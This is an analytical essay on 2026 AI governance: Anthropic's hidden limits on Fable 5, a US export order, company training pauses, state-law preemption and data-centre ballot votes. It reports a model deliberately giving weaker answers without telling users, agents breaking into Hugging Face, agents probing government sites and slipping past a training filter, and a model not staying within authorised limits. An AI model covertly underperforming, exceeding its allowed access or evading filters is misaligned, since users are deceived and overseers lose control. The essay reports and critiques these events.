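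### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic's least defensible restriction was meant to make Fable 5 less useful for building frontier language models, because recent models had become able to speed up their own development. Fable 5 would give these requests a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user, rather than refuse or hand them over to Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page safety document, and critics found it within hours. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that it expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

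The secrecy had a technical purpose. When people can see that a filter has blocked them, they can reword their request until it gets through, so a visible filter has to be robust, which takes time. Hiding the filter removes that feedback. Anthropic said it could therefore target hidden limits more narrowly and release the model sooner, in a post reproduced in frb1's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

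But hiding the limits also removed any chance of appeal. A researcher who received a bad answer could not know whether the question was too hard, the model had made a mistake, or Anthropic had classified the work as a threat. Someone testing the model's abilities might have published inaccurate results. Because those affected could not identify the cause, the company would have heard few complaints about work wrongly classified as a threat and might have concluded that such errors were rare.

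Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports criticism of the policy from people who usually disagree. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". Dean Ball thought it greatly strengthened the argument that laboratories exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopoly. Howard objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried for researchers who build AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

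Anthropic apologised and said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In response to its critics, it would now show users when it sent requests about frontier language models to a weaker model. But it would still reroute those requests, keeping a power that Konwinski said it should never have assumed.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June, when the model had been public for two days, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the weakness to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told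 Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. Both sources are anonymous and have a reason to blame the other side.

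At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

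### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The letter cited national security but did not describe the specific concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The next day, David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the fullest public explanation in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a further reason from an unnamed source, who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the order.

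Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but objected that the power should come from a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had received only spoken evidence. It also said that the weakness was narrow, that weaker public models could do the same things, and that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

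Outside experts supported much of this. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the researchers had asked ordinary defensive questions, which the model should answer. A group of security leaders argued in an open letter that the order took the best tools away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". He said that the government had relied on powers that lawmakers never designed for publicly available AI services, and that American courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech.

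The order also had defenders. Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning" and agreed with the administration. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to We Got This Covered.

Officials could also point out that Anthropic had called unfiltered Mythos models too dangerous for the public. They had about a day to judge whether a small hole in the safeguards meant that larger ones existed. Anthropic assured them the hole was small, but it stood to lose a great deal if they disagreed. A temporary shutdown was a defensible precaution because the government could later lift it but could not undo a successful attack on the banking system.

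The terms of the order fit that defence badly. A weakness in Fable 5's filters would help an American criminal as much as a foreign one, yet the order restricted people by nationality. It also covered Mythos 5, which the vetted partners already used without the hacking filters, so a flaw in those filters was no reason to take the model away from them. A suspected Chinese leak would have been a better reason, but it would not easily explain the treatment of Mythos Preview, which had similar abilities. Constantin reports that two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept their access to the preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

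### How the order ended

Anthropic negotiated with the government to end the controls. Its senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, writing that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

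In return, users got a stricter model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the method Amazon reported, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work. In its tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had. If so, the classifier mostly blocks help that people can easily get elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the department, which issued its order while the old safeguards were in place. However, the centre was judging the safeguards as a whole, and Anthropic chose which of its conclusions to report.

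The order also changed how later models reach the public. One official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called this a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models more widely in July, after a preview that the government required. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

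The officials who issued the order answered to an elected president, so they had a better claim than Anthropic's executives to decide for the public. But their order gave no one else a clear standard to follow. Anthropic has since begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a weakness by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to discover and use. These scores would make the next decision more predictable, but the companies proposing them will also be subject to them, so a legislature or an independent agency would need to decide how high a score justifies a shutdown.

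### Who lost access, and what this suggests about motive

Biologists have waited the longest for access. In August, Fable 5 still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professionals could not yet use it for research or drug development. By September, a verification programme run with the US government had enrolled its first life scientists. Security professionals had a similar programme, which initially covered only less capable models. By November, organisations in both fields could apply for Mythos 5.2. Unlike the original list of partners, this system allows outsiders to apply, although Anthropic both writes the rules and judges the applicants.

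People outside the United States have had less access than Americans even without an export order. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only American organisations could use it, although the company said it was working with the government to include others. Kaushal complains that whether an Indian firm's defence is classed as an attack may depend on a foreign company's filter. He notes that Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July. He also claims that attackers face no classifier, which is true only of those who use unfiltered models, as serious attackers probably do.

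Some businesses lost privacy when Anthropic began keeping all data from Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for misuse, even for customers who had negotiated for it to keep none. After customers objected and OpenAI offered better terms, Anthropic softened the rule to let customers store the data on their own servers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Competition evidently gave customers some of the protection that an appeal would have.

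Little in this record suggests that Anthropic thinks ordinary people are stupid. Its stated reasons for the restrictions concern criminals, hostile states and rival developers. A company could use such reasons to hide a low opinion of its users, but the design of most of the filters is consistent with the stated reasons. The filters cover abilities that could be used to hurt strangers, and Anthropic has narrowed them several times as its classifiers improved. The vetted version of the model also cost no more than the public one, which is odd if the aim was to sell privileged access. The record does show that Anthropic was willing to inconvenience many harmless people in order to release the model early.

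The evidence for a market motive is stronger, especially for the limits on AI research. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using its models to develop competing ones, and the hidden limits helped to enforce that ban. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* infers that the company was worried about rivals, especially in China. Anthropic's measures against copying serve both safety and commercial purposes, since a copied model can spread dangerous abilities without safeguards and also takes away customers. The company's most specific claim about preventing misuse is that its techniques against copying cut the amount of data that copiers collected by 90% to 99%.

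For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic instead limited how much the models improved during training at certain tasks that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. The limit therefore applies to the vetted partners as well as the public. This partly answers Howard's objection that Anthropic restricts everyone except itself, but only if the company's own researchers must also use these models rather than a more capable internal version.

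## Who decided the pace of frontier AI in 2026

In June, a Commerce Department order took two finished models away from their users within hours, but it set no limit on how fast Anthropic could build the next ones. Petitioners, state lawmakers and voters all tried to influence that pace over the following months, but the companies made almost every decision that slowed it.

### A ban that the public could lift

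The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories want to prohibit building superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported more than 50,000 signatures.

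The statement does not define buy-in. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But that 95% probably includes people who were unsure and people who wanted only light regulation. The poll also could not show what the public would want once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, which is when buy-in would start to matter.

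A poll would be the cheapest way to measure public support, but also the easiest to manipulate. The AI Policy Institute's survey showed that support for a ban can depend heavily on the alternative offered, so whoever wrote the question could largely determine the answer. An independent body would have to publish the wording and the required majority in advance. A referendum would let everybody vote, though Austria's became partly a vote on its chancellor. Members of a citizens' assembly would understand the question better, but a small assembly can misrepresent the balance of public opinion by chance. The most convincing test would probably be a large deliberative poll followed by a vote in an elected legislature that was free to refuse.

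Someone would also have to decide whose buy-in counts. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation, but people in India and China had no clear preference. If opinion on superintelligence followed the same pattern, the ban could be lifted under a worldwide count against the wishes of most Americans.

"Strong" buy-in presumably means more than a bare majority. If 60% of the public had to agree, 41% could keep the ban in place. That would give a minority a lot of power, although at present a few companies can go ahead without any public vote. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, calls it simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the condition about scientific consensus, but the buy-in condition goes further, because people could refuse a perfectly safe superintelligence that would take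 their jobs.

### Two letters in July 2026

OpenAI and Google joined a letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, but Anthropic did not. In its reply, quoted by Willison, Anthropic warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. It asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They worried mainly that AI would soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.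 In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both of their companies endorsed the letter. One observer compared the signatures with LinkedIn headcounts and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed. The letter is good evidence that senior people at these companies were worried, but it is weak evidence of what the other 96% of employees thought, since they may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen it.

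Someone could sensibly support both letters, since one concerns who may use and modify a model and the other how fast the frontier advances. But the two aims would conflict if a company published the weights of a model near the frontier, because developers in countries that had not joined a slowdown could then build on it.

Critics of "Pacing the Frontier" said that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. The signatories reply that they asked for an international effort for this reason. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wants coordination that each side can verify, and thezvi's post includes the argument that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. These replies answer the objection to slowing alone, but they do not show that either government could tell what the other's data centres were computing. The signatories admit that the tools for this do not yet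 exist.

Critics also accused the companies of bad faith, because a company that wants to slow down can simply do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why a company might want to slow down and still not do it. Suppose two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race. Each would gain customers by racing while the other slowed, and lose them by slowing alone. Each is then better off racing whatever the other does, so both race. This is a good reason to want an enforceable agreement, but it does not excuse every failure to slow down alone. Within two months, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their training independently, so competition did not rule out at least short pauses.

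Other critics suspected the companies of protecting their markets. Rivals who agree to build less can look like a cartel, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI acknowledged when he signed the letter that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues. Whether an agreement would protect the leading companies depends on its design, which the letter left open. A limit on only the largest training runs would give smaller companies time to catch up, but requiring an expensive licence for any serious training would keep them out.

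Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thought the letter was too mild. The letter opens by noting that a better future "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it immediately. Milder wording probably attracted more signatures, but it made the letter less useful for telling the public how much danger the signatories saw.

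Wolfe wrote that OpenAI wants democratic processes, rather than individual laboratories, to set the pace of progress, and that this is impossible unless the public and policymakers know what the laboratories are doing. The letter, however, gave the job of developing tools for slowing AI to a government that had spent two months restricting models "with few rules or transparency", as Fortune (2026) put it. Better tools would not by themselves make the people using them more accountable.

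### Companies that stopped themselves

OpenAI paused work most often, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company says it paused for two weeks in August some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

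OpenAI began a second, broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to an agent that had slipped past a filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

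OpenAI didn't need public approval to stop its own work, but restarting could endanger people outside the company, and OpenAI kept sole control of that decision. Its standard for restarting, being "confident", is also one that only the company can apply. The public could have judged the restart better if OpenAI had said which tests its safeguards had to pass and let outsiders run them.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could notice a problem before release, but the company can end the arrangement unless a contract or a law prevents it.

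### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If an auditor finds that a company has broken its own rules, the accord gives the public no right to make the company follow them.

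The accord did not set a pace, and Trump did not want one. He promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, and had recently said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". As an elected president, he had a stronger claim to make this choice than any company's chief executive. But because the government did not set a pace, most of the practical decisions still went back to the companies, and each could choose its own pace.

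| Decision | Who made it | What outsiders could see | The public's formal means to contest or enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in August | OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' own accounts | None |
| Broader pause in September | OpenAI | Its report and a promise about when it would resume | None |
| Independent evaluators, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | A public commitment | None, without a contract or a law |
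| White House accord, 29 September | Trump and six companies | The promises and perhaps some audit results | None in court, though voters can punish a president's party |

### State laws and attempts to override them

California, Illinois and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, with New York's taking effect in January 2027. A failed Utah bill is a good example of what state lawmakers want. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Rules like these give outsiders more information and can be enforced by state officials, but they don't limit how fast a company develops AI.

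The lawmakers who led the work on the three laws seem to recognise this limit. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, they asked the laboratories to create a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Elected lawmakers were asking private companies to set the pace, presumably because their own laws gave no state the power to do so.

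Federal officials and members of Congress have repeatedly tried to limit what states may do.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court | States with "onerous" AI laws became ineligible for some broadband money |
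| February 2026 | A White House letter opposing the Utah bill | The bill died in the state Senate |
| June 2026 | A draft bill in the House of Representatives with a three-year override of state laws | 203 state lawmakers objected to a three-year freeze |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some state laws as already overridden | The commission asked for public comments |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | One of its two authors began rewriting it |

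In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, argues that a president cannot abolish state laws by himself. He may be right, but federal pressure can work without a legal victory. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, the White House opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, who then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The opposition evidently did not ruin him politically, though AI may have had little to do with his victory.

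Technology companies have a reasonable argument for one national rule. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group, points out that conflicting state rules cost small businesses the most. His group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Fiefia accepts that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objects to freezing state laws while Congress decides what to do. He told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

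### How an elected government can oppose most voters

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, yet they elected a president who refuses to slow it. One explanation is that a vote for a candidate covers every issue at once. Suppose 65 of 100 voters want slower AI, but only five of them would change their vote over it. A candidate who opposes a slowdown loses those five votes but can win them back with a slightly more popular policy on prices, so he can win the election even though 65 voters disagree with him about AI.

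The public's wishes are also vague enough that a president can interpret them as he likes. Americans want to slow AI down, stay ahead of China and keep the medical benefits. Trump can claim to serve the last two wishes while ignoring the first.

Money and procedure make inaction even easier. A federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and survive a possible veto. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) points out that opponents can therefore block or dilute a bill much more easily than supporters can pass one. An industry that wants to be left alone can keep its freedom by winning at any one of these stages, even if a majority wants new rules.

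A ballot measure avoids most of these obstacles because it puts a single issue directly to voters. Nobody has held one on the pace of frontier AI, but in November 2026 dozens of towns and counties voted on the data centres that make such AI possible.

### Votes on data centres

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for data centres and other large projects. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across the contests opposed development and that citizens had started more than half of the measures. A campaign group claimed, without independent confirmation, that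 technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, but money clearly failed to win these votes.

The results are excellent evidence that people in these places did not want data centres nearby, but weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because the measures were concentrated where residents already had a dispute. National surveys provide some of the missing evidence. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% of respondents, and 52% of Republicans, opposed having data centres in their communities.

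The same survey let people explain their opposition in their own words, whereas earlier polls had given them fixed lists of reasons. The environment came up most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%). Distrust of AI may be more common than that figure suggests, since people tend to mention whatever would affect them first. In the CBS exit poll, those who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres in their communities, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain more about a world that seemed to be speeding up beyond their control than about any particular use of AI, and the Minnesota truck driver had told reporters much the same thing.

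Local votes have done little to slow AI so far. Many of the November measures were narrow, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some last only 180 days, and the most common kind restricts facilities above a power threshold, typically 25 megawatts. State law often protects projects that are already approved. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed just three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027.

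Local votes on data centres mostly determine which communities have to live near them, because a company refused by one town can build in another and train the same model there. Bans may even help companies that already have data centres, since scarcity is likely to raise rents, according to The National Law Review. But if enough places refused, the shortage of computing power would eventually slow development.

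A few ballot measures give residents lasting control over data centres. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026), a Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. No company's pause gave the public comparable control.

### Company money on both sides

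Two networks of political committees tried to influence the next Congress's views on AI through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, but part of its money came from the AI company Anthropic, so voters who disliked company influence could not avoid it by supporting the side that favoured regulation.

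| Network | Spending | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher win rate does not show that voters preferred light regulation. Its side did much worse in competitive races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side favoured by cryptocurrency and AI committees had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. That count combines the two industries, and cryptocurrency companies spent far more than AI companies.

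Money seemed to make the clearest difference in the primaries. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he lost a congressional primary in June even though Public First had spent $15 million to help him. The result may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees protested, which suggests that staff can sometimes restrain an executive more quickly than voters can. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks then largely stopped giving direct support in general elections.

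Winning candidates also did not always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. Donations buy a better chance of being heard, which may be enough for donors who want to stop or weaken a bill.

### How far AI decided the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Polls seem to differ widely on how much AI contributed to this. Mills reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove 1% of votes, the least of any option he offered. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and an NBC exit poll had a similar result for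 AI and data centres together.

The two findings are compatible. Buchanan reported what drove people's vote, while CBS and NBC let them say that several things mattered. A voter who cared most about rent and quite a lot about a data centre down the road could appear in both results. Neither figure shows how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue. A committed Democrat could truthfully call data centres a major factor even if they would have voted for the same candidate anyway.

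Most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area, but the issue was not enough to stop them voting for Republican candidates. In the August survey, opponents of data centres favoured Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still linked to favouring Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and personal characteristics. Some voters may have moved towards Democrats because of data centres. Others may have adopted their party's view of data centres, or disliked both data centres and Republicans because their bills had gone up.

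Other explanations for the result are stronger. CBS News (2026) found that most voters called inflation a hardship and disapproved of Trump's tariffs and his military action against Iran. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. In South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, a Republican senator lost despite millions of dollars from committees that favour the AI industry. Public First called the night "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but her defeat came as Republicans were losing across the country. The issue of AI probably helped some Democrats in close races, but the available polls do not show that it decided any of them, let alone control of Congress.

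### Congress and the companies in December

Democrats nevertheless have reason to act on AI, since more than half of voters said it mattered to them. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. By early December, Democratic leaders had not decided whether to create a special House committee on AI, which some incoming committee chairs opposed because it would take power from them.

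Passing such a law would be difficult even with Democratic majorities in both houses. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House members from outside their majority. A bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members formed an AI safety caucus in November, but joining it doesn't commit them to a particular bill.

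Trahan's bill would give the government much more information about how quickly AI was speeding up its own development, but it wouldn't limit the pace. A group of business leaders has gone further, proposing to let the government stop companies from deploying models that pose a catastrophic risk. No federal law gives it that power yet. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, when the new Congress meets, and the company alone will decide when to start.
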